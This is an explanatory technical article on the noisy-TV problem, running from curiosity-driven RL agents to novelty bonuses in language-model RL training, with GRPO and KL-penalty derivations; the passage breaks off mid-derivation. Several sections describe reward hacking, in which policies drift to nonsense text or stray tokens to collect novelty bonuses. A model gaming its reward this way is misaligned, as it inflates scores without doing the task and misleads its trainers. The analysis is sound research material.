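# The noisy-TV problem for novelty rewards on generated text

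## Novelty bonuses and how a language model is trained with one

A novelty bonus is extra reward that a learning system earns for output that differs from a set of earlier or neighbouring outputs. Developers of language models add one during reinforcement learning, when a model produces text, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. They usually want to stop the model from giving everybody the same answer, or to get it to try solutions it would rarely sample otherwise. The bonus can lead to the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for novelty or surprise settles on a source of randomness because it keeps producing something new. The name comes from curiosity-driven agents, which could earn reward endlessly by watching a screen of static. In text, the counterpart of static may be nonsense, a rare word or an abrupt change of subject.

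### The model as a policy

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a distribution over responses, written π(y | x) and called the policy in reinforcement learning.

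Training needs a reward r(x, y), a single number for a whole response. One common source is a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. People compare responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. Another is an outcome reward, usually 1 or 0, which checks only the final answer, for example against the known solution of a mathematics problem. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that outcome rewards are sparse, because the policy must find a useful line of reasoning in an enormous space before it receives any reward. Either kind of score can serve as the quality reward, the part of the reward that represents how good a response is.

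The training algorithm samples some responses, subtracts a baseline from each one's reward to get its advantage, and raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to that advantage. Takashiro and colleagues explain that a fixed baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

Training on the reward alone can push a policy into text that scores well and no longer reads like ordinary language. The usual restraint is the KL penalty. Before reinforcement learning starts, developers freeze a copy of the model, the reference model, and treat it as the standard of normal text. They then subtract a cost that grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that copy:

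maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The averages are taken over the policy's own responses, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large for a response that the policy now produces often but the reference model would almost never produce.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give with β standing for the inverse of the weight used here:

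π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

So training reweights the reference model's responses exponentially by their reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about seven times as likely as the other at β = 0.05, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. With a weak penalty, a small gap in reward becomes a large gap in behaviour, whether the reward gap comes from quality or from a novelty bonus.

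Some developers leave the penalty out. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, did not use one.

### Scoring responses against each other

Most of the work on novelty bonuses for language models now uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of G responses, often six or eight, and takes the group's own average as the baseline:

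A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm applies each response's advantage to all its tokens, so a correct answer reinforces all the text that led up to it, including any irrelevant remarks.

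If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats these two cases as the characteristic weaknesses of GRPO. These cases are one reason to add a novelty bonus, since it separates responses that the quality reward scores the same.

### Why developers want more variety

The broader reason is that post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on raw text, narrows what the model produces. Dierking and colleagues call this narrowing the intended effect, since developers want good behaviour to be reliable and bad behaviour rare, but it also makes legitimate alternatives less likely. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct four separate times where to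 shop online for a leather wallet, and it answered Amazon each time. When they trained a smaller model of the same family with plain GRPO against a reward model, its count of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of diversity through the successive training stages of Olmo 3, sampling 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. The two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity of meaning, and the effective number of different responses fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Reinforcement learning caused little of this drop. Most of it came earlier, from supervised training on example responses and, in one version, from further training on preference pairs. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the diversity. This need not conflict with the drop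 that Li and colleagues measured, because they began with a model that had already been through post-training and used a reward model on ordinary chat prompts. Some of the lost variety was also not worth keeping, because it consisted of wrong answers. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the narrowing to fewer kinds of correct answer.

Another reason to use a novelty bonus when training reasoning models is to encourage exploration. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists rewards for novelty or curiosity among the ways to steer a model towards parts of the solution space that ordinary sampling seldom reaches. Hu and colleagues trained a small model with such a bonus, given only for correct responses, and its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 4.0 points higher than with plain GRPO.

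### The general form

Nearly all of these methods fit one template:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + λ · b(y; S)

Here r is the quality reward, b is the novelty bonus, λ is the bonus's weight, and S is the comparison set, meaning the texts or the model against which novelty is measured. Li and colleagues multiply quality by novelty instead of adding them, because the two scores are on different scales and one can dominate the sum.

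The weight λ determines how much lower in quality a novel response can be and still earn a higher total reward. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) uses a reward of 0.5 plus a novelty term for a response that agrees with the majority of the group, and −1 plus a novelty term for one that disagrees. As long as the novelty term stays below 1.5, a response that disagrees cannot outscore one that agrees. Above 1.5 the two reward ranges overlap, and the paper's experiments gave worse results at large weights. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) keeps the bonus small, at most 20% of the largest quality reward.

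In GRPO, λ is not always the weight that training applies to the bonus. If every response in a group is wrong and earns 0, and wrong answers can also receive the bonus, the rewards differ only in λ · b. When the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, λ cancels, so a bonus with a weight of 0.001 steers the update as strongly as one with a weight of 1. Hu and colleagues add their bonus after the division so that it cannot distort the scale of the task reward, and Li and colleagues omit the division.

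The choice of S matters just as much. Often it consists of the sibling responses, the others in the same group. It can also include earlier responses to the same prompt, which Hu and colleagues keep in a memory alongside the siblings, or outputs of the reference model, which *Creative Priming* (2026) offers as an optional extra term. Siblings are convenient, but they interact badly with GRPO. In a group of two, both responses get the same distance bonus, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, that a bonus built from pairwise distances keeps none of its intended weight in a group of two, a third in a group of four, three sevenths in a group of eight, and always less than half. A developer who sees no effect may well raise λ, which is the correct remedy for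 a simple added distance bonus if the group has more than two members. A bonus measured only against a fixed outside set loses no weight in this way, so the same λ can give the bonus quite different weights in two methods that look similar.

### The main kinds of bonus

The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave it. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with probability one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) add a bonus for the average surprisal per token under the policy itself. They call this average perplexity, though the word normally means its exponential. Both are high when the model gives the text a low probability. They warn that simply adding the bonus can reward improbable text of poor quality. They class this as reward hacking, which means raising a score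 without doing what the score should measure.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* instead computes its bonus from the reference model's probabilities, so the bonus counteracts the KL penalty. Part of that penalty subtracts β from the reward for every unit of surprisal under the reference model, and the bonus adds λ for each of the same units. Once λ exceeds β, training rewards the policy for moving away from normal text.

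Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is: H = −Σ π(v) log π(v), summed over the vocabulary. It equals the next token's expected surprisal. If one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06 whichever token the model produces, whereas the surprisal of the rarer one is 4.6. An entropy bonus therefore rewards uncertainty in general, and Dai and colleagues object that it does not penalise confident mistakes. Across 600 partial solutions to hard problems, Hu and colleagues found a weak tendency for those written with lower entropy to lead to a correct answer more often.

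*Unshared word sequences.* An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. One version of the bonus, which Li and colleagues tested with n = 4, is the share of a response's n-grams that occur in none of its siblings. Such scores take little compute but don't measure meaning. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) uses a related score to measure novelty against either the siblings or an outside pool of responses. Under its rules, a response too short to contain a full sequence counts as entirely novel unless it copies a reference exactly, though most responses in its experiments were far too long for this to matter. The failure to measure meaning matters more. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues saw variety of wording rise from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

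*Embedding distance.* An encoder is a network that turns texts into vectors, which should be close together when the texts have similar meanings. The bonus is the distance between the vectors in S and the response's vector. Hu and colleagues use the distance to the nearest vector, which is almost zero if the response nearly copies any earlier one. Averaging the distance over all of S lowers the bonus less for such a copy. Encoders may not distinguish long chains of reasoning well. Dai and colleagues sorted such responses into cells by their embeddings, intending to reward those in rarely visited cells, but most fell into the same few cells or neighbouring ones. Li and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict whether two responses mean the same thing, and count how many of a response's siblings differ from it.

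A prediction-error bonus uses a small network that learns to predict something about each situation the policy reaches. The bonus is the size of the network's error, which should shrink as the situation becomes familiar. In random network distillation, which *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes, the network predicts the output of a second network with fixed random weights. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a prediction-error bonus, token by token, to a reward-model score with a KL penalty. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) uses two small networks to score whole reasoning paths instead.

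### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks for one way to use up stale bread, and the policy produces three responses. The first suggests croutons. The second suggests soaking the bread in custard and baking a pudding. The third reads "lantern seven of oblique marrow, the quorum velvets under tax". A reward model scores their quality at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. An embedding distance scores their novelty at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.95, since the two recipes resemble each other and the third response resembles neither. With λ = 0.5 the totals are 0.95, 1.0 and 0.575, and the update favours the pudding. With λ = 2 they are 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0. The group's mean is now 1.67, so only the nonsense has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely and both recipes less likely. The nonsense gets the highest total once λ exceeds about 1.3. The threshold is that high only because the reward model gave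 the nonsense such a low score; if it had scored all three responses equally, any positive λ would have been enough. The policy can keep getting a high bonus without repeating the same nonsense, because a new string of unrelated words can be just as far from everything before it. Output that scores high on the novelty bonus but has no value to a reader is a degenerate solution, and a policy that settles on it has run into the noisy-TV problem.

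## The original failure in curiosity-driven agents

The noisy-TV problem comes from research on agents that explore mazes and video games. At each step, the agent receives an observation, usually an image, and chooses an action, which leads to the next observation. The task reward may come only at the end, such as at the exit of a maze, and an agent that moves at random may never earn it. A curiosity bonus gives the agent something to learn from before then. One common form is the prediction-error bonus. A second network, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and the agent receives a bonus based on the model's error. The agent should soon earn little in familiar places, so it has a reason to move on.

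### Who described the failure and who named it

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an agent a bonus for its model's prediction errors. He described the flaw in this approach in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). If part of an environment is random, the model keeps making errors there, so the agent keeps earning the bonus where the model has nothing left to learn. He proposed rewarding the agent for improvements in the model's predictions instead.

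Schmidhuber tested his remedy in an artificial world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. One network predicted the reactions, and another estimated how reliable those predictions were. The agent earned a bonus when the estimated reliability changed. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent acted at random. The experiment supports the remedy, but it doesn't measure the original failure because it didn't include an agent rewarded for prediction errors, only random search.

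*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) uses the example of the screen of static and restates the idea in terms of data compression. An observer who discovers a pattern can store past observations in fewer bits, and the bonus is the number of bits saved. An agent that stays in the dark soon has nothing left to compress because everything it sees is the same, and an agent in front of white noise cannot compress what it sees at all. Neither makes progress, so neither earns a bonus. Schmidhuber rejects the measure of information used in standard information theory as an account of novelty because it assigns a high value to white noise.

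*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) credits the television example to a 2010 article by Schmidhuber and adds one of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It is less clear who came up with the name. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) cites a 2018 paper for the noisy-TV problem, but *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) already called it a common thought experiment that year, so the name was probably in use before then.

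### Why learning cannot remove the error

Suppose the next observation is a single number Y. Given the current observation and action, Y has mean μ and variance σ². If the model predicts f, its expected squared error is:

E[(Y − f)²] = (μ − f)² + σ²

This follows from writing Y − f as (Y − μ) + (μ − f) and squaring the sum. The cross term, 2(Y − μ)(μ − f), averages to zero because Y − μ does, which leaves the two terms on the right.

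The first term, called epistemic uncertainty or reducible error, is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome. Learning can shrink it to zero. The second term, called aleatoric uncertainty or irreducible error, is the variance of the outcome itself, which stays the same however good the model becomes. A bonus for prediction error rewards the agent for both terms.

In a simple example, an agent can visit a room or watch a screen, and its reward is the squared error of its model's prediction. The room always produces the number 3. The model starts by predicting 0 and halves the remaining gap after each visit, so the squared error is 9 on the first visit, then 2.25, 0.56 and 0.14. The screen shows +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best prediction is the average, 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every time. The room gives more reward than the screen only on the first two visits.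 Its total reward can never exceed 12, whereas the screen gives that much every 12 steps.

More randomness means a larger bonus. If the bonus is the surprisal of the next observation instead of the squared error, then even with a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome. That is 0.7 nats for the screen with two equally likely pictures and 6.9 nats for a screen with a thousand equally likely pictures. As Burda and colleagues point out, the agent will look for the transitions with the highest entropy.

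They add that this can happen even when the environment isn't truly random. A weak learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or an observation that leaves out something important can all produce errors that never shrink. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π. A short program can compute them, but a learner that relies on simple statistics can only guess the next one.

### The maze with a television

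Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by changing what the model predicts. They argued that useful features should represent whatever the agent can control and whatever can affect it, but not the leaves in the breeze. They trained a network to infer from two successive observations which action the agent had taken between them. The leaves don't help with this, so training doesn't encourage the network to represent them. The dynamics model then predicts the network's features, known as inverse-dynamics features, instead of pixels.

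An agent trained with the method got a perfect score in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms, even when Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the image with white noise. An agent whose model predicted pixels solved the same task without the noise but did much worse with it. However, the noise in this test did not depend on the agent's actions.

Burda and colleagues used a maze with nine rooms and started the agent in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it earned +1 for reaching the goal. With only this reward, it did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent control of the noise through an extra action that changed the channel at random.

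Burda and colleagues tested two bonuses, one for errors in predicting inverse-dynamics features and one for errors in predicting the features of an untrained random network. They report the results as learning curves, without summary numbers. The television drastically slowed learning with both bonuses, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The agents were also earning the task reward, which may be why they didn't stay at the television indefinitely.

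Inverse-dynamics features help little here because changing the channel is one of the agent's actions. A new picture on the screen is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so representing the television helps the network predict the agent's action.

The maze was artificial, and Burda and colleagues had not seen the same behaviour in their experiments on ordinary games. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a second paper by some of the same researchers, soon reported it in a game with no added television. They trained an agent with a dynamics-error bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a standard way to stop agents memorising a sequence of moves. At the boundary between two rooms, a repeated step could change which room the agent saw next,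 so the model could not predict the room. The agent learned to go back and forth across the boundary. Its final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

### Random network distillation

The second paper's remedy was random network distillation, one of the bonuses that researchers have since tried on language models. The network with fixed random weights, called the target, turns each observation o into a vector f(o). The predictor learns to produce the same vector, and the bonus is its remaining error:

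b(o) = ‖f̂(o) − f(o)‖²

The predictor receives an observation and must match the target network's output for it, so it does not have to predict what the agent will see next. The same observation always has the same correct output, so the variance term in the earlier equation is zero.

Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error. The predictor may have been trained on too few similar examples, the target may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity to match the target, or training may have failed to find the best available predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. They argue that their method removes errors from randomness and from missing information or capacity, because its target is deterministic and the predictor can be large enough to match it.

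On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent's final average score was 8,152, above the human average of 4,753, and the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. After collecting all the rewards it could reliably get, the agent often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations stayed rare in its experience because they were hard to reach.

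Observations can still be random even when the correct answer for each one is fixed. A screen with only two pictures would soon stop earning a bonus, because the predictor would learn the correct vector for each. But a screen of 1,000 pixels, each black or white at random, has about 10³⁰¹ possible pictures, and the agent will almost never see the same one twice. Every picture can then earn a bonus, because the method is meant to reward observations with too few similar examples. The bonus falls only if the predictor learns to match the target on static in general.

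*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a maze where the agent carried the television. One of its four actions was to watch the television, which produced a new image of white noise each time. The task was to find a red box, for a reward of +1. Le and colleagues compared the bonuses at seven moments in an episode, two with white noise, three with ordinary walls and two with the red box in view. Random network distillation gave its highest bonuses to the white noise. Over four million training steps, the agent with this bonus also did worse at the task than one with no bonus.

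Le and colleagues reward the novelty of a prediction error instead of its size. Their method represents the error as a vector of differences between the prediction and the outcome. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, then reconstructs that vector using a memory of earlier errors in the same episode. The bonus is the reconstruction error, so it falls as the autoencoder learns to reproduce a kind of mistake that keeps recurring. They expected the autoencoder to handle white noise by copying its input to its output.

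Le and colleagues' method reduced the bonus for static and made the agent watch less television, but static still earned a higher bonus than the red box did. In this maze, the method raised the average task return of random network distillation by about 25%, to 0.9, a modest gain over the 0.85 of the agent with no bonus.

### Remembering observations and subtracting noise

Another approach stores the observations from the current episode and rewards the agent for a new one according to its distance from the nearest stored one. Reachability memory, a method from 2018, measures distance by the number of steps it takes to get from one observation to the other. All frames of static are one button press apart, so once the agent has seen one, it should get no reward for the rest. Pixel differences would be a poor measure, because any two frames of static differ in about as many pixels as two unrelated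 images.

In practice a network has to estimate that distance for frames it has never seen. Hou and colleagues explain that methods of this kind need a varied collection of memories before they can tell static from a new place, and until then they give large bonuses for noise. The researchers tested EDT, a recent version based on the number of steps between observations, on images of handwritten digits. One starting image, a 0, always led to the same image again, while the other, a 1, led to a random digit from 2 to 9. EDT gave the random transition the larger bonus throughout the test.

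An agent can also subtract the noise directly. Its network predicts both the next observation and the variance of its own error, and the bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of that variance. With correct estimates and a multiple of one, the bonus for the screen in the earlier example is 1 − 1 = 0. The room has no variance to subtract, so its bonus is unchanged.

The method depends on estimating the noise accurately early in training, when this is hardest because a single large error looks the same whether it comes from noise or from too little training. If the network underestimates the noise, the agent keeps watching the screen. If it attributes errors caused by too little training to noise, it cancels the bonus in places where the agent could learn something. On the handwritten digits, a system called AMA that uses this method needed about 400 steps before both transitions stopped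 earning a bonus, and until then their bonuses differed. Hou and colleagues conclude that an AMA agent would temporarily prefer the random images.

### Paying for learning progress

Schmidhuber's original remedy rewards reductions in error, so it doesn't require estimating the variance. In the earlier example, the room's error falls by 6.75 after the first visit, by 1.69 after the second and by 0.42 after the third. These reductions can't total more than 9, however often the agent returns. The screen's error never falls, so the agent earns no reward for watching it.

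For a long time, the objection to rewarding learning progress was practical. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it, and Burda and colleagues called such methods computationally demanding and hard to scale. Hou and colleagues set out to reduce the computation needed with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring.

They first define the problem formally. The next observation is:

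o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

Here g(s′, a) is the part that the new state s′ and the action a determine, and ε is noise unrelated to how the environment works. The noise may be constant, like a television that is already on, or the agent's own action may trigger it. The noisy-TV problem arises when a bonus rewards uncertainty due to ε, which more experience cannot reduce. As ε grows, it accounts for more of the bonus.

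The method uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and training updates it at regular intervals. An error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update, given the current observation and action. It learns this from a fixed-length queue of recent errors. The bonus is:

b = (predicted log error before the update) − (actual log error now)

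The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observation. If the update helped, the current error is smaller than the error model's prediction, and the agent receives a positive bonus. For pure noise, the current and predicted errors settle around the same average, so the bonus may be slightly above or below zero on a single step but averages zero over repeated visits.

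Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends on proportional improvement. With one update after each visit to the room in the example, the error would fall to a quarter of its previous value each time, and the bonus would always be ln 4, or about 1.4, even after the error had become tiny. The bonus would disappear only when the error stopped falling. This happened in the digit test, where both the fixed and the random transition stopped earning a bonus after about 150 steps.

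Hou and colleagues also relate the bonus to information gain, which measures how much new data changes the probability distribution over a model's parameters. Under their assumptions, the expected bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and each is zero when the other is. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality only guarantees that a large information gain comes with a large bonus, not the reverse. The proof also assumes independent Gaussian noise, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to say what holds without it. They also show why the method needs an error model. If it used the error of one particular earlier model instead of an expected error, the bonus could be negative even when the model had learned something.

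They then tested exploration in a maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, with no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs. EDT was slightly ahead in the maze without noise. Across all three versions, Learning Progress Monitoring averaged 7.6% more places than the runner-up.

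The differences were larger in *MountainCar*, a simple task in which an agent controls a car's position and speed. Hou and colleagues added an action that froze the car and returned random numbers as the observation. They measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited.

| Bonus | Visited without noise | Visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
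| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance from remembered observations (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Learned distance between states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Inverse-dynamics features lost the most, which fits the earlier result that they offer little protection against noise the agent can trigger. Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least, but four other methods explored more when there was no noise. It led model disagreement by six percentage points in the noisy version, but its results varied by about 15 points across only five runs, so its small drop is better evidence for the method than its first place.

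Adding the random photographs to Atari games lowered Learning Progress Monitoring's score by 3.9% on *Space Invaders* and 4.7% on *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% on *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, the strongest method on the unmodified *Space Invaders*, lost its entire score on that game when the photographs were added. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, whereas random network distillation needed 50 million.

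Hou and colleagues still describe reliable exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem. They write that most earlier methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data to filter out noise. Their tests use noise with nothing to learn, which is the easiest case for a bonus based on progress. Such a bonus would also reward an agent for learning a pattern irrelevant to its task. Schmidhuber accepts this because he assumes that a better explanation of past observations can only help an agent predict the future and solve its tasks.

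## Why noise is the cheapest novelty in text

In the maze with a television, the agent changed the channel and the environment chose the next picture at random. Ordinary text generation has no such outside source of randomness. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes it as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added to the end. *Hista and Numca* (2026) writes the same rule as a transition with probability 1.

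A bonus for errors in predicting the next state, like the one that slowed the agents in the maze, would therefore be zero here, because a dynamics model is always right if it just appends the token to the text. This makes the noise term ε zero in the equation that Hou and colleagues use to define the noisy-TV problem. Models that use tools are an exception. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that a tool can add an outside observation to the text, and the policy may have no way to predict it.

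The randomness can also come from the policy's own sampling. This is worse than a noisy television in one respect, because training can increase the noise. If the bonus is a token's surprisal under the policy itself, without the limits that Dai and colleagues place on theirs, its average is the policy's entropy. The policy maximizes that entropy by choosing every token with equal probability, which gives ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats per token, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

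### The supply of unseen strings

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, strings of 100 tokens. To estimate how many are plausible, assume that ordinary text has an entropy of 3 nats per token. Most 100-token strings from such a source then have a probability near e⁻³⁰⁰, so about e³⁰⁰ strings, or 10¹³⁰, account for nearly all its output. There are therefore about 10³⁴⁰ implausible strings for every plausible one.

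No training run could use up either set. Even at 0.5 nats per token, there would be about 5 × 10²¹ plausible strings, and a run that samples a billion responses would cover at most about one in five trillion of them.

The oldest kind of novelty bonus, which counts visits, fails on generated text. A typical version gives a bonus of 1/√N for a state that the agent has visited N times, so the bonus fades as the state becomes familiar. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) argued that raw counts are of little direct use in practical settings because agents rarely revisit a state. When each state is a whole response, N is almost always 1 and the bonus almost never fades. *Count Counts* (2025) identifies the varying length of responses and the vast number of possible actions as the main obstacles to using count-based methods on language models.

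A novelty bonus favours noise once the policy starts to repeat itself. Before then, if every response earns a bonus of 1, GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean. Suppose the policy has given the same answer 100 times, so that the bonus has fallen to 0.1. Either a new idea or a stray token at the end of the old answer would bring it back to 1. New ideas are hard to find, but there are 50,000 possible stray tokens and 2.5 billion pairs of them.

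Rewording has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues call it count fragmentation and study it in tree search, where a model explores alternative continuations of a partial solution. In one of their trees, two branches made the same substitution in different words, while a third used a different method. The search had visited the first wording eight times. It had visited the second wording and the different method once each, so it gave those two the same exploration bonus. They prove that when every inferior option has m equivalent versions, a search that counts the versions separately eventually loses m times as much reward as one that counts them together. The proof assumes a finite set of options and a search that tries each one once before comparing them. With 10¹³⁰ plausible strings, the search would never finish trying each one.

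Counting works better on a smaller set. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count final answers to mathematics problems. Their models produced fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many samples. A reworded solution with the same answer adds to the same count. They also exclude the tokens of the final answer from the policy update, to prevent what they call bonus hacking. Presumably the policy could otherwise learn to write unusual answers just to earn the bonus. The simplest version of their bonus did not consistently improve test results. They suspect the cause was repeated visits to wrong answers, which teach the policy nothing after the first visit because the checker's verdict on an answer never changes.

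### When noise beats good text

A noisy response has a higher total reward than a good one when

λ(b_noise − b_good) > r_good − r_noise

Let Δb be the difference in novelty on the left and Δr the difference in quality on the right. Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest total reward, so it produces only noise once λΔb exceeds Δr.

With the penalty, the best policy reweights the reference model's responses exponentially by their reward, as described earlier. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each response, on the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. In logarithms the result is

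log π\*(y) = log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + constant

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reaches the same policy by rewriting the objective as a distance from it. The constant is the same for every response, so it disappears when one response's equation is subtracted from another's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state the resulting ratio for any two responses. Substituting R = r + λb gives

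π\*(noise) / π\*(good) = [π_ref(noise) / π_ref(good)] · exp((λΔb − Δr)/β)

The same formula compares all noise with all good text, provided that every response within each class has the same total reward.

Suppose the reference model produces noise a millionth as often as good text, β is 0.05 and Δr is 1. The table is calculated from these illustrative values.

| λΔb | Noise relative to good text | Noise as a share of output |
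|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1.5 | 0.022 | 2% |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 2.0 | 485 | 99.8% |

The two are equally common at λΔb = Δr + β ln(10⁶), or 1.69. The penalty raises the threshold from 1 to 1.69, but a developer who increases λ gradually would see almost no effect until just before the threshold. A smaller β gives less protection, with a threshold of 1.14 at β = 0.01 and only 1.01 at β = 0.001. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common.

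GX-Chen and colleagues checked the underlying formula in a small simulation without a novelty bonus. One outcome had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was less likely under the reference model. The formula predicted that the policy would switch which outcome it favored at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

### What the threshold leaves out

The calculation assumes that each response's bonus is fixed, but a bonus measured against siblings changes as the policy changes. Suppose good responses lie 0.35 apart on average and noise lies 0.95 from everything, including other noise. If a fraction p of a large group is noise, the average distance is 0.95 for a noisy response and 0.95p + 0.35(1 − p) for a good one. The advantage of noise is therefore 0.6(1 − p), which shrinks as noise spreads because good text becomes more unusual too. With λ = 1, a quality gap of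 0.3 and no KL penalty, noisy and good responses earn the same total reward when half the output is noise. The advantage does not shrink this way when the bonus is measured against the reference model or a fixed pool of texts.

The formula also describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach because it can reinforce only what the policy samples. If one response in a million is noise, a run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 responses each would produce about one noise response. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses a prediction-error bonus on mathematics problems. Even with very large values of λ, its student model was better than the base model. Beating the base model is a weak test, but the result shows that a large λ need not ruin a model.

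A policy is much more likely to produce a few stray tokens than whole pages of noise. If it gives a total probability of 0.1% to badly fitting tokens at each step, about 10% of its 100-token responses will contain at least one. If a single stray token is enough to raise the bonus, training can start from those responses and add more stray tokens.

The KL penalty is also weakest against disturbances of this kind. Slocum and colleagues split it into two parts:

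−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the average surprisal of its text under the reference model. Because the penalty subtracts the entropy, it partly rewards randomness. Suppose that a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary has an average surprisal of 15 nats under the reference model. At β = 0.05, always inserting the same odd token with that surprisal adds 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 to the penalty. Inserting a different random token each time adds only 0.05 × (15 − 10.8) = 0.21, because the random draw has 10.8 nats of entropy. A hundred random tokens would add 21, which few novelty bonuses could offset. At this strength, the penalty protects well against long runs of random tokens but does little to prevent one or two.

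### A bonus that cancels the penalty

Now let the bonus be the response's total surprisal under the reference model, b = −log π_ref(y | x). Substituting it into the best policy gives

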